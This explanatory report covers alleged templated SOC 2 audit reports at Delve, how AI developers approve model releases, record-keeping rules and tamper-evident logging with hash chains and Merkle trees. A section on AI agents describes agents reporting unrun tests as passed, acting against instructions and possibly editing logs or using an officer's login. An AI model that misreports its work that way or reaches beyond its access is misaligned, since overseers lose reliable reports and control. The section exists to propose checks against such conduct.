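Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance and that audit firms signed them without any real checking. Most of the evidence comes from a spreadsheet that someone emailed to Delve's customers in December 2025, with links to clients' draft reports. Inc. reports that Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, confirmed the leak a few days later but told customers that it did not affect the validity of their reports.

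DeepDelver counted 575 files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports (259 of them Type II) and 81 were forms for a different standard. The same sentence about security software that scans devices automatically appeared in 493 of the 494 reports, and an ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492. The sentence about security software comes from section 3, which the audited company is supposed to write. Its repetition suggests that Delve's clients used the same description of themselves, but it is only weak evidence of what the auditors did.

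The wording also changed in batches. According to DeepDelver, more than 100 reports had identical text, then a few had a small correction, and then came another uniform batch. In early August 2025, for example, someone added "The" to the start of "Organization has established an organization chart", and all later reports had the new version. DeepDelver argues that this proves the reports were produced centrally instead of through separate audits. The pattern is good evidence of a shared master file, but an audit firm could also keep and edit one.

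Other details suggest that software filled in the drafts. In one row of the spreadsheet, nearly every field contained only the letter "g", and another row contained strings such as "sdf". DeepDelver found the same letters in the matching drafts, and the draft for the company called "g" included an auditor's report. Somebody was probably doing a normal test of the software, but the draft still matters because no auditor can have examined a company that didn't exist.

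DeepDelver makes a more serious claim about draft reports for real clients. The drafts allegedly contained the auditor's opinion, the tests and the results before the clients had supplied a signature, a short description of the company, a network diagram and a chart of key roles. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises a related allegation, that conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended.

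One draft had the cover of an audit firm called Accorian but, according to DeepDelver, the licence number of another firm, Accorp, which raises the question of who was authorised to sign it. Someone may have corrected the number before the final version.

According to DeepDelver, Delve's form for recording a board meeting came with default minutes that covered budgets, risks and hiring plans, with blanks for the action items and the next meeting date. DeepDelver says their company adopted the default text for a meeting that never took place. The account is first-hand but anonymous, and it is also an admission that the company, a Delve client, submitted false evidence.

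The most useful evidence concerns four controls that, in all 259 Type II reports, allegedly had the same result: nobody could test them.

| Control | Reason given in every report |
|---|---|
| The company documents security incidents and learns from them | Nobody reported a security incident |
| The company tells staff about significant changes in key roles | There were no significant changes |
| The company has insurance against cyberattacks | Nobody reported a cyber incident |
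| The company deletes a customer's data when the customer leaves | No customer left |

An auditor can properly give this kind of result when, for example, no customer left and so there was no deletion to check. But the reason given for the insurance control doesn't fit, because an auditor can test that control by reading the insurance policy, whether or not there has been an attack. Two of the four results are also missing the same verb ("because there no"). A careful auditor might overlook a missing word in standard text, but someone who had tried to test the insurance control would probably have noticed that the reason didn't apply.

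### Delve's denial and later changes

Delve denied that it fakes reports in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, which Inc. dates to 20 March 2026. The company says it only automates the preparation, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It describes its pre-filled minutes, policies and forms as starting points that customers are responsible for changing.

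According to Delve's response, customers receive a draft report to edit, and "next" the auditors test the controls and issue the final version. It is unclear whether Delve or the auditors provide the draft. If the drafts already contained test results, as DeepDelver alleges, then by Delve's own account the results were written before the tests. The process could still be honest if the auditors replaced a default result whenever their tests contradicted it.

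Comparing drafts with final reports could show whether auditors changed anything. DeepDelver compared them for two clients, Ziina and Cluely, and found no difference in the text except the auditor's digital signature. DeepDelver says the same is true of every other company in the spreadsheet, but gives only these two examples. Two pairs are too few to support that claim, because even if auditors changed one report in 20, two reports chosen at random would both be unchanged about 90% of the time (0.95²). By the formula used for sampling labels, it would take 59 randomly chosen pairs, all unchanged, to be 95% confident that auditors changed fewer than one report in 20.

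In later statements, Delve still denied faking evidence or signing reports, but it offered customers a free second audit, a free test of their defences against hackers, and engagement letters from auditors. An engagement letter confirms that an auditor agreed to do the work, but it is weak evidence that the auditor did it. The second audits could be more informative. If new auditors find that some clients did change key staff or lose customers during the original period, the original results were wrong for those clients.

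In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He announced that Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards and halting "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". The halt implies that such automation existed, but not that it wrote auditors' conclusions.

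Kaushik also accused the leaker of buying Delve's service under false pretences and stealing data for a smear campaign. He said the posts mixed invented claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context. But he described the spreadsheet as Delve's own, so it is hard to dismiss as a forgery. The leaker could still have altered some of the linked reports or left out ones that looked better. Each Delve client can check for alterations by comparing the leaked draft with the copy it received.

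### Are such reports templates anyway?

Delve makes a reasonable objection to much of this evidence. It says most compliance platforms offer a fixed set of controls based on published standards, so reports will share structure and language. It also says the templates came from the auditors.

The objection works for some parts of a report and not for others.

| Part of the report | Should it repeat across companies? |
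|---|---|
| Statement of the auditor's duties | Yes, the standards largely determine it |
| List of controls | Often, if companies use the same platform |
| Description of a test | Often, though the samples should differ |
| Description of the company's systems | Only where the systems are the same |
| Result of a test | Only where the facts are the same |
| Reason why nobody could test a control | Only where the same event failed to happen |

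The sentence that appears in 493 reports belongs in the fourth row of this table. Hundreds of young software companies may well have similar security software, so the repetition is only moderately suspicious. DeepDelver's hosting examples are a little worse for Delve, because the drafts allegedly described a company's network in the same words whether it used Amazon, Google or Microsoft, changing only the provider's name. The four results from the Type II reports belong in the last row, where the objection is weakest.

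One audit report suggests that companies can share a template without sharing results. According to DeepDelver, the software company Lovable used Delve but had a different auditor, Prescient Assurance. Lovable's report contained Delve's standard company description, including its errors, but the auditor's opinion, tests and results all seemed specific to Lovable. In contrast, the one company in the leak that replaced the standard description with a detailed one of its own allegedly received the same tests and conclusions as everyone else.

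How surprising is it that 259 reports all found no significant change in key staff? If each of n companies has a probability p of such a change, and the companies are independent, the probability that none of them has one is

(1 − p)^n

If each of the 259 companies had a 2% chance of a change, the chance that none had one would be 0.98^259, or about 0.5%. On average, about five would have had a change, and the standard sentence would have been false for them.

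The 2% figure is an assumption. It seems low for start-ups over several months, but "significant" is vague and a company might not mention a change. The number of companies is also uncertain, because the spreadsheet contained test entries and repeated drafts. The table gives the probability of no change at any company under other assumptions.

| Number of companies | 1% chance of a change | 2% chance | 5% chance |
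|---|---|---|---|
| 259 | 7.4% | 0.5% | less than 0.001% |
| 200 | 13% | 1.8% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 0.6% |

If the 259 reports covered only 100 companies and changes were rare, the uniform result would be unremarkable. With close to 200 companies and a 5% chance of a change at each, it would be almost impossible unless someone had copied it. The result about customers is probably even harder to explain, because a company with hundreds of customers will usually lose at least one in a few months, though some of the clients may have had very few customers.

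Multiplying the probabilities for all four results would be a mistake, because some of the results can have the same cause. A company with three employees and no customers, for example, would have no staff changes, no departing customers and probably no reported incidents. The insurance result doesn't belong in the calculation because its problem is the mismatch, not a lack of variation.

### Who wrote the conclusions

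Suppose each of the 259 companies had a 2% chance of a different staff result. If someone had looked into each company separately, the probability of a uniform result would be about 0.5%. If the sentence came from an unchanged template, the probability would be 100%. Under these assumptions, the likelihood ratio is about 190 in favour of the template.

That ratio doesn't help determine who wrote the template, because the drafts would look the same whether Delve wrote the sentence or an audit firm wrote it and gave it to Delve. The calculation also covers only drafts, so it can't establish that auditors signed final reports without testing anything. An auditor could have made inquiries after receiving the draft and corrected any wrong results.

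The spreadsheet was Delve's, and DeepDelver links some of the test entries to Delve staff, including an email address that it attributes to one of Delve's founders. If that is right, people at Delve were generating drafts that contained auditors' conclusions. This is compatible with Delve's statement that auditors provided the templates. Development Corporate reports that Accorp, the audit firm that DeepDelver names most often, has denied any affiliation with Delve. If both the denial and the spreadsheet are accurate, it isn't clear how Accorp's licence number got into the drafts.

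The edit history of the master file would settle much of this, since it should show which account first entered the sentence about key staff and which account added "The" in August 2025. The auditors' working papers matter even more to anyone who relied on the reports, because they could show whether the review took place. If an auditor asked each client for a list of people who joined or left, received the lists and found no significant change, then the review took place, no matter who typed the sentence. If the auditor never asked, the result was unsupported, even for the companies where it happened to be true.

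### What has happened since

By early April 2026, Delve was no longer part of Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, describes this as a removal, while Selin Kocalar, Delve's other founder, called it "parting ways". In a video on 3 April, she and Kaushik again denied the allegations and blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor". Y Combinator may have had several reasons for ending the relationship, and its decision isn't a finding about audit standards.

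Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* reports that Lisa Gill filed a class action against the AI data supplier Mercor in a federal court in California on 1 April 2026. She claims that Mercor lacked basic protections against hackers and so exposed its customers and its current and former contract workers to identity theft. Captain Compliance, which sells compliance services itself, blames Mercor's reliance on Delve. The claims it describes are about Mercor's security, so a ruling on them might not decide whether anyone fabricated an audit.

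These accounts include no finding against Delve by a court, a regulator or the AICPA. The accusations are therefore less firmly established than the SEC's findings on BF Borgers, where investigators determined who had used the usernames and which meetings had never taken place.

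## Safety approvals at AI developers and the records that rules require

A developer that approves its own model for release also keeps nearly all the records of that decision. An investigator can test that approval in the same ways as an audit sign-off, but few people outside the company can see the necessary records.

### Who approves a release, and what outsiders can see

At OpenAI, an advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. According to Firstpost, when OpenAI adopted this arrangement in 2023, a testing team sent the group monthly reports on catastrophic risks, and the board could overrule a decision by chief executive Sam Altman and his leadership team to approve a release. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since replaced, gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer.

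A board can overrule a release only if its directors receive the reports in time. If the minutes contain no overruled release, the directors may have agreed with every decision, or they may have received the reports after the model was public. An investigator can tell which by comparing the date each director received a report with the release date.

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. The card normally gives the company's conclusions but not the internal recommendation or minutes behind them.

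| Record | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Release date | Yes, from the announcement and the product itself |
| Published safety framework and system card | Yes, and a saved copy will reveal later edits |
| Test by an outside evaluator | Partly, by asking the evaluator which version it tested and when |
| Advisory group's recommendation | Only if the company publishes or leaks it, or a court or regulator obtains it |
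| Leadership's decision and board minutes | Only in the same ways |

According to Sidley, California's frontier AI law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The public can't easily read these summaries, because the law provides a confidential channel for them and exempts some reports from public records requests. But the state will hold a dated copy, so a developer that later rewrote its assessment would risk contradicting the summary it had sent.

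### Three GPT-4 features and one approval

OpenAI's directors were better placed than outsiders to check safety approvals, and one of them reportedly found a claimed approval that the records didn't support. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises the account by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about the company. In that account, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and learned that the committee had approved only one.

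She tested Altman's claim by asking for the record behind it. This was easy because he had named a committee and three specific features, each of which should have had its own approval. A general assurance that the features had been "through safety" would have been much harder to test.

Asking for all three approvals also mattered, because a director who picked one feature at random would have had a one-in-three chance of choosing the approved one and finding nothing wrong. Asking for any two would have exposed the problem, but with so few approvals there is little reason to sample.

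The account doesn't establish why the statement was wrong. Altman might have misunderstood a briefing or treated a favourable committee discussion as an approval. Messages sent before the board meeting might help explain the error because they should show what he had heard about each feature. A vote recorded after the meeting would not make his earlier statement true.

Microsoft should also have had records of the committee's decisions, since it was a joint committee. A second company's records are more useful than its word. In a letter to Altman, two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, describe secret testing of a model that OpenAI's safety board had not yet approved. Microsoft first denied the testing, then reversed itself after a report by a former OpenAI employee and questions from the press. The server logs would have been better evidence than either company's statement.

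A similar dispute came up in May 2026, when a court heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

This claim concerned permission to skip a review, so the safety board might have had no record of the model. The lawyer who supposedly gave the permission could confirm or deny it. If the advice exists, the legal department should be able to produce a message or at least name who gave it. A company can make such claims easier to check by requiring a signed exemption for every skipped review, so that a missing review without an exemption counts as a failure.

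Murati testified under oath about a conversation she took part in, so her evidence is stronger than a second-hand account. She now runs a rival company, but she said she wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports.

Courthouse News reports that former directors and an employee said they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". If she is right, Toner's method could not have worked for that release, because directors can't ask for the approval of a product they don't know about. Zilis had a personal connection to Musk's side of the case, since she works for one of his companies and has four children with him.

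*There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer cited directors who had called Altman dishonest, Altman mostly asked for the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of the accusation. OpenAI has defended him. Board chair Bret Taylor said an independent review of Altman's dismissal found it was not based on "concerns regarding product safety or security", according to Silicon UK.

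Taylor's reply is about why the directors dismissed Altman, but they could have had other reasons and still have received a false statement about the three features. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case concerned OpenAI's change from a charity to a profit-making company, so the verdict doesn't establish whether the directors received a false statement either. The committee's records would be the best evidence, and OpenAI and Microsoft could both look for them.

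### Approvals reported by AI agents

The person who tells a board about an approval may be relying on a report written by an AI agent, a model that can run programs and use other tools. The agent can carry out a safety check and write up the result, but it can also write "all 212 tests passed" without having run the tests.

An AI agent's report on its work can be wrong without any attempt to deceive. A test command that finds no tests to run may finish without an error, and the agent may describe this as a pass. The agent may also report a long job as complete when it stopped halfway, or drop the word "not" when summarizing earlier work. People make these mistakes too, but an agent can repeat one across hundreds of reports before anyone reads them.

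The remedy is to compare the agent's report with the test server's own log. For example, an agent might report that all 400 checks passed when the server's log has completed runs for only 391 of them, and three of those runs failed.

400 − 391 = 9 reported checks without a completed run

9 + 3 = 12 reported passes without support

The 12 unsupported passes are 3% of the total. Some of the nine missing runs may have taken place on another server, so someone should look for them before concluding that the agent invented them. Software can match all 400 passes, so the company doesn't need to sample here.

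Matching the agent's report against the log is useful only if the server writes the log and the agent can't change it. A model may act against its instructions in order to finish a task, so its account shouldn't be able to edit or delete log entries. An agent that writes both the report and the log is like a vendor that supplies both the labels and the session records.

If an agent reports that a safety officer approved access to a restricted system, that report should be checked against the approval system, which should contain an entry from the officer's own session naming the action and the period it covers. Agents also need their own accounts, because approvals made by an agent through the officer's login will look like the officer's, and no one reading the log later can reliably tell them apart.

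Several agents can also make one check look like many. If one agent reports that a test passed, a second repeats the result in a risk summary and a third cites both, the file contains three approvals based on one test. Requiring each report to cite the original test's run number would expose the repetition.

Reading time is a helpful test for human reviewers but almost useless for an AI agent, which can process a 60-page report in seconds. The company can instead log exactly what text the agent received. If the software cut the report off after page 40, the agent's approval can't cover the last 20 pages. Even a complete log doesn't show whether the agent's judgment was good, so a person who signs based on its summary should open at least some of the underlying results.

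### Logs, signatures and protection against alteration

Record-keeping rules impose different duties that can sound alike. A log records events, such as the start and end of a test. An attributable signature ties a decision to one identifiable person. Protection against alteration makes either record hard to change, or at least preserves the earlier version. A developer can have perfect logs and still not know who approved a release, or have a signed approval that anyone in the company can edit.

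Two older American rules are useful for comparison. AS 1215 sets out what financial auditors must document about their work, and 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records and signatures at companies that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, including drug makers.

| Rule | Logs | Attributable signature | Protection against alteration | Who keeps the record, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
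| AS 1215 | Working papers, not automatic logs | Names and dates for whoever did and reviewed the work | No deletions after the file closes, and additions need a name, date and reason | Audit firm, seven years |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Yes, with automatic times | Yes | Yes | Regulated company, for as long as other FDA rules require |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, on test reports | No specific duty for these records | Provider, at least six months for operating logs and ten years for documents |
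| EU code of practice | Descriptions of evaluations, not automatic logs | No general duty | Yes, against "unintended" changes | Developer, ten years |
| Illinois SB 315, audit report | Not specified for the report | Yes, the lead auditor's | Not specified for the report | Developer, while it deploys the model plus five years |
| White House accord | No | No | No | No period set |

### What auditors and drug makers have to keep

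AS 1215 requires an audit file to contain enough detail for an experienced auditor unconnected to the audit to understand what the team did and concluded. The file must also identify who did each piece of work, who reviewed it and when. In 2024 the American audit regulator decided to shorten the deadline for assembling the final file from 45 days after the report to 14. After the deadline, the firm may not delete anything from the file.

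These rules did not stop BF Borgers, whose staff filled in the required names and dates. Documentation rules are still useful in such a case because they require the firm to keep its papers, so an inspector can request them and compare this year's with last year's.

Part 11 has stricter requirements for the software. Systems must automatically record when someone creates, changes or deletes a record, and a change must not hide the earlier entry. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Each signature must be linked to its record so that no one can copy it to another document by ordinary means.

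Recording what each signature means would be particularly useful at an AI developer. Someone who signs a risk report might have written it, checked its calculations or accepted the risk, and a name alone doesn't show which. If the release later causes harm, each signer can claim to have had a lesser role.

Under Part 11, each electronic signature must belong to one person, and nobody else may reuse it. Companies must also set up signatures so that using someone else's takes the cooperation of at least two people. A firm whose owner takes part in the fraud can get around this safeguard. Borgers, for example, allegedly gave one employee several usernames, which already involved two people.

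Detailed technical rules can also be costly to follow. In 2003, six years after it issued Part 11, the FDA announced that it would use discretion in enforcing several parts, including the specific requirement for audit trails. Companies still had to follow other FDA rules on their records. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can, and the FDA's experience supports this. But a requirement to record a name and date and keep the earlier version doesn't depend much on the technology, and companies have met such requirements for decades.

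### European rules

The EU AI Act's most detailed record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in listed areas such as hiring and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 10, the provision that comes closest to regulating labels, requires providers to manage how they collect and prepare training data, including annotation and labelling. Their technical documentation must also describe labelling procedures where relevant.

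None of this requires a session record for each label. A provider could document a sensible procedure and still train on the 250 labels in the earlier example ledger that have no matching sessions. China's draft annotation standard is stricter on this point.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically while they operate. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. These logs describe what the system did in use, so they rarely help anyone check a training label or a release approval. They are more useful for checking human reviewers in certain systems that identify people remotely, such as by face recognition, because those logs must identify the people who verified a match.

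Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation and several other documents for longer, until ten years after the system goes on the market. The technical documentation must include test logs and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. This is the Act's most relevant requirement for detecting a fabricated test, because an investigator can compare a signed report with a log that the provider had to keep for the same period.

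The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the listed areas and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Before those dates, an investigator can't assume that a provider has the records just because the Act describes them.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, fall under a separate part of the Act. Their developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to keep model documentation for ten years. Those that develop the most capable models also document their evaluations and safety measures and report on these models to the EU's AI Office, so the office has its own copy of the company's claims.

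Under the code, signatories should protect model documentation from "unintended alterations". Backups and limits on who can edit a file would probably satisfy this requirement. The wording doesn't seem to cover a manager who deliberately changes "more testing needed" to "approved", so an investigator would want stronger protection.

### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it requires an independent third party to check each developer's compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit and safety framework duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As of December 2026, no developer has had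 to produce an audit report under the law.

The auditor will have to report its methods, any conflicts of interest, whether the developer substantially complied and where the developer departed from the rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys the model plus five years.

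The auditor must also assess the developer's "internal controls", including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the safety framework. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law doesn't otherwise define internal controls. An auditor could read the term narrowly and inspect an organisation chart, or could pick several releases and ask to see the approval for each. Only the second approach would be likely to find a case like that of the three GPT-4 features.

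The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit (Cooley, 2026). The developer chooses the redactions, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. DLA Piper and Morrison Foerster both say that the version sent to the state is also redacted. If so, only the developer and perhaps the auditor will have the complete report, and other readers won't be able to tell whether a redaction covers a trade secret or a missing test.

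California and New York have similar laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, but neither requires an annual independent audit. Publishing a framework is also a different duty from keeping logs or signed approvals. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to requiring such records, because it required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for someone else to repeat them. New York later amended the Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to make it more like California's law, so the 2025 text isn't a reliable guide to what developers must keep.

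Under the June 2026 version of California bill AB 1405, as reproduced by CalMatters, the state would set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, give each auditor a unique number and let people report misconduct. Unregistered auditors could not sell or conduct the audits the bill covers. A customer could check whether the number on a report belongs to the firm on its cover, a detail in dispute in one of the Delve drafts, but registration wouldn't show that the auditor did the work.

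Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported AB 1405 and a companion bill, SB 813, and described the two as complementary. Lawmakers had recently amended SB 813, so older summaries may be out of date.

### The White House accord and the federal position

The newest commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both.

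The committee could repeat Toner's check if it receives the underlying records as well as summaries. But the commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) don't mention logs, signatures or retention periods. The accord also leaves open the choice of auditor and test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both claim a successful audit after very different amounts of work.

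Congress could still change the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas including third-party auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

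*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would also add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Agents are most likely to run the checks in those projects, so an auditor would need the servers' logs as well as the agents' reports. Her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes by 1 December.

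The next day, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* on a debate in Washington over state laws. An industry representative wanted one national standard, while a Utah legislator objected to a proposal that would block state rules for three years. If Congress passed such a block in 2027 and it covered existing laws, Illinois's audit requirement could disappear before the first audit.

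## Tamper-evident records: how they work and what they cannot show

Rules can require a developer to keep a signed approval for ten years, but the developer still holds the file and could edit it during that time. If the approval is a database entry, the edit may leave no marks. Paper records once gave some protection against this. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes the bound laboratory notebook, where it is hard to remove or insert a numbered page without leaving marks, especially if a notary stamps the book regularly.

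Tamper-evident records expose changes but can't prevent them. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that preventing deletion requires physical means, such as a paper printout or a write-once disc.

### From a hash to a chain

A vendor can store a hash, a short value calculated from the data, beside every label. If someone changes the label from B to A, the stored hash no longer matches. A good hash function also makes it practically impossible to find two different records with the same hash. But anyone who can change the label can probably replace the hash too.

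A hash chain ties the entries together by including the previous hash in each new one:

h(i) = H(h(i − 1) ‖ record i)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. In this example, a vendor changes the second of four labels and then recalculates everything after it. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters (real ones often have 64).

| Entry | Original label | Original hash | Hash after the change |
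|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Item 17, prefers A | 5c1e | 5c1e |
| 2 | Item 18, prefers B | 90ab | d274 |
| 3 | Item 19, prefers A | 2f67 | 8b03 |
| 4 | Item 20, prefers A | e81d | 46fa |

A custodian who changes an entry can recalculate the hashes that follow it, and the new chain will be just as consistent as the old one. The hash function is public, and an ordinary computer can recalculate 10,000 entries in well under a second. A chain that stays with one custodian can therefore reveal accidents and clumsy edits, but not changes by a custodian who rebuilds it.

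### Giving the latest hash to outsiders

Giving the latest hash, or digest, to someone else makes such a change detectable. If the requester received "e81d" before the change, they can see that it doesn't match the "46fa" at the end of the vendor's new chain. One digest is enough to check all four labels, because each hash depends on everything before it.

Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, according to *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020), which includes photographs from 2018 of the company's then-current hash printed in the New York Times. To rewrite an older record without detection, Surety would have to replace every surviving copy of the newspaper.

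Haber and Stornetta suggest that a company hash every document it creates, collect the hashes in a daily log, and timestamp only the log. They reason that people often don't know which documents will cause trouble until much later, when it is too late to alter them. This method suits labels well because a vendor that sends a digest every evening commits itself to the day's labels before it knows which ones the requester will recheck.

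The custodian can still rewrite anything added since the last digest. If the vendor sends one at midnight, it has almost 15 hours to change a label submitted at 09:16. Hourly digests would cut that to less than an hour.

### Trusted timestamps

A digest is more useful if an outside party also certifies when it existed. The usual method is RFC 3161, an internet standard published as *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001). A company sends the digest to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed token containing the digest and the time. The standard requires the company to check that the token covers the right digest, comes from the right authority and is fresh. The company can check freshness by comparing the token's time with a trusted clock or by looking for a large random number that it put in its request.

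A timestamp shows that a document existed by a certain time, but the document may be much older. Haber and Stornetta therefore treat a timestamp only as evidence that nobody backdated the document. Suppose a developer released a model on 20 May and the earliest timestamp on its approval is from 23 May. The developer may have approved the model before the release and stamped the file late, but the timestamp is not evidence that it did.

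To show that a document isn't older than its stated date, its author has to include something nobody could have known before then. A sign-off containing the hash of a test's results can't have been completed before the test ended. But the reviewer could still have written the conclusion first and added the hash afterwards.

Timestamps also depend on the hash function. If researchers find a practical way to make two documents with the same hash, every old timestamp that used the function becomes doubtful. Haber and Stornetta propose timestamping the old certificates again with a newer function before the old one fails.

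### Independent witnesses

A dishonest timestamping service could backdate a certificate. In Haber and Stornetta's first defence, each certificate contains the hash from the previous client's request, and the service tells each client who came next. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for theirs, check that it contains the disputed hash, and then go on to the client after that. To backdate a document undetected, the service would need a chain of fake clients longer than even the most suspicious person would check.

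They also proposed a version without a central service, in which a fixed public formula uses the document's own hash to pick k witnesses. Each witness signs and dates the hash. A forger can't choose friends as witnesses, but can keep making small changes to the document until the formula happens to pick only dishonest people. If a share ε of possible witnesses is dishonest, this takes on average

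(1/ε)^k attempts

If a tenth of people are dishonest, a forger would need about 10^30 attempts to draw 30 dishonest witnesses, far too many for any computer. If half are dishonest, the number falls to about a billion, which is feasible. Haber and Stornetta write that even 90% dishonesty wouldn't require a prohibitively large number of witnesses, but keeping the figure at 10^30 would take about 656 for each document. A few witnesses with opposing interests seem more practical for an AI developer, as long as they don't share an owner.

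### When an intruder takes over the log

Sometimes the custodian is honest and the danger is that somebody else will take over the machine, such as a hacker or an AI agent that gains access to the server recording its tests. Schneier and Kelsey designed a log for this case. The logging machine and a trusted machine begin with the same secret key. The logging machine uses the key to authenticate an entry, replaces the key with its hash, and erases the old one:

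key(j + 1) = H(key(j))

A hash is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, so an intruder who captures today's key can't work out yesterday's. The intruder can delete yesterday's entries but can't forge replacements, and the trusted machine will discover the damage the next time it checks the log. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines record each other's latest hashes, so that altering one log would make it conflict with the others.

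This design does not protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine records. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes Kelsey's own caveat that such logs work only if the logging machine is trustworthy when it writes them. A vendor that plans to invent labels has the key from the beginning and can keep a copy.

### Merkle trees

Checking one old label in a hash chain is slow because an auditor has to recalculate every hash between that label and the latest digest. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimate that this could take 800 MB of data in a log with 80 million events. When they used a tree instead, the proof took about 3 KB.

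A Merkle tree hashes the records in pairs. With eight labels, it looks like this:

```
                  root
              /          \
         h1234            h5678
         /   \            /   \
       h12   h34        h56   h78
       / \   / \        / \   / \
      h1 h2 h3 h4      h5 h6 h7 h8
```

The bottom row contains the hash of each label. Each hash in the rows above is computed from the two directly below it, so h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 joined together. The root depends on all eight labels and serves as the digest.

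Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to know whether label 3 is in the log. The custodian supplies the label and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then works upwards:

1. Hash label 3 to get h3.
2. Join h3 and h4, and hash them to get h34.
3. Join h12 and h34, and hash them to get h1234.
4. Join h1234 and h5678, and hash them to get the root.

If the result matches the root that the auditor already has, label 3 is in the log. This is an inclusion proof. Eight is 2³, so the proof takes three hashes, and doubling the number of labels adds only one more. A log of 1,048,576 labels, or 2²⁰, needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that comes to

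20 × 32 = 640 bytes

Certificate Transparency already uses trees of this kind in public logs of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. The logs let a site's owner notice a certificate issued without permission. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), an experimental specification, shows that a tree doesn't have to be full. In its example with seven entries, the proof for the first entry needs three hashes and the proof for the last needs two. Under the specification, a log also puts one marker in front of records and another in front of pairs of hashes before hashing them, which prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record.

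### Showing that nobody rewrote the past

An inclusion proof covers one label at one moment. A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose a vendor shared the root h1234 on Monday, when the log had four labels, and the full root on Friday. To prove consistency, the vendor only needs to supply h5678. The requester appends h5678 to Monday's root and hashes the result. If the hash matches Friday's root, the first four labels are unchanged.

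Other sizes take more hashes. In Laurie and colleagues' example, growing from three entries to seven takes four. A log of n entries requires at most log₂(n), rounded up, plus one, so a log of 1,048,576 labels requires at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

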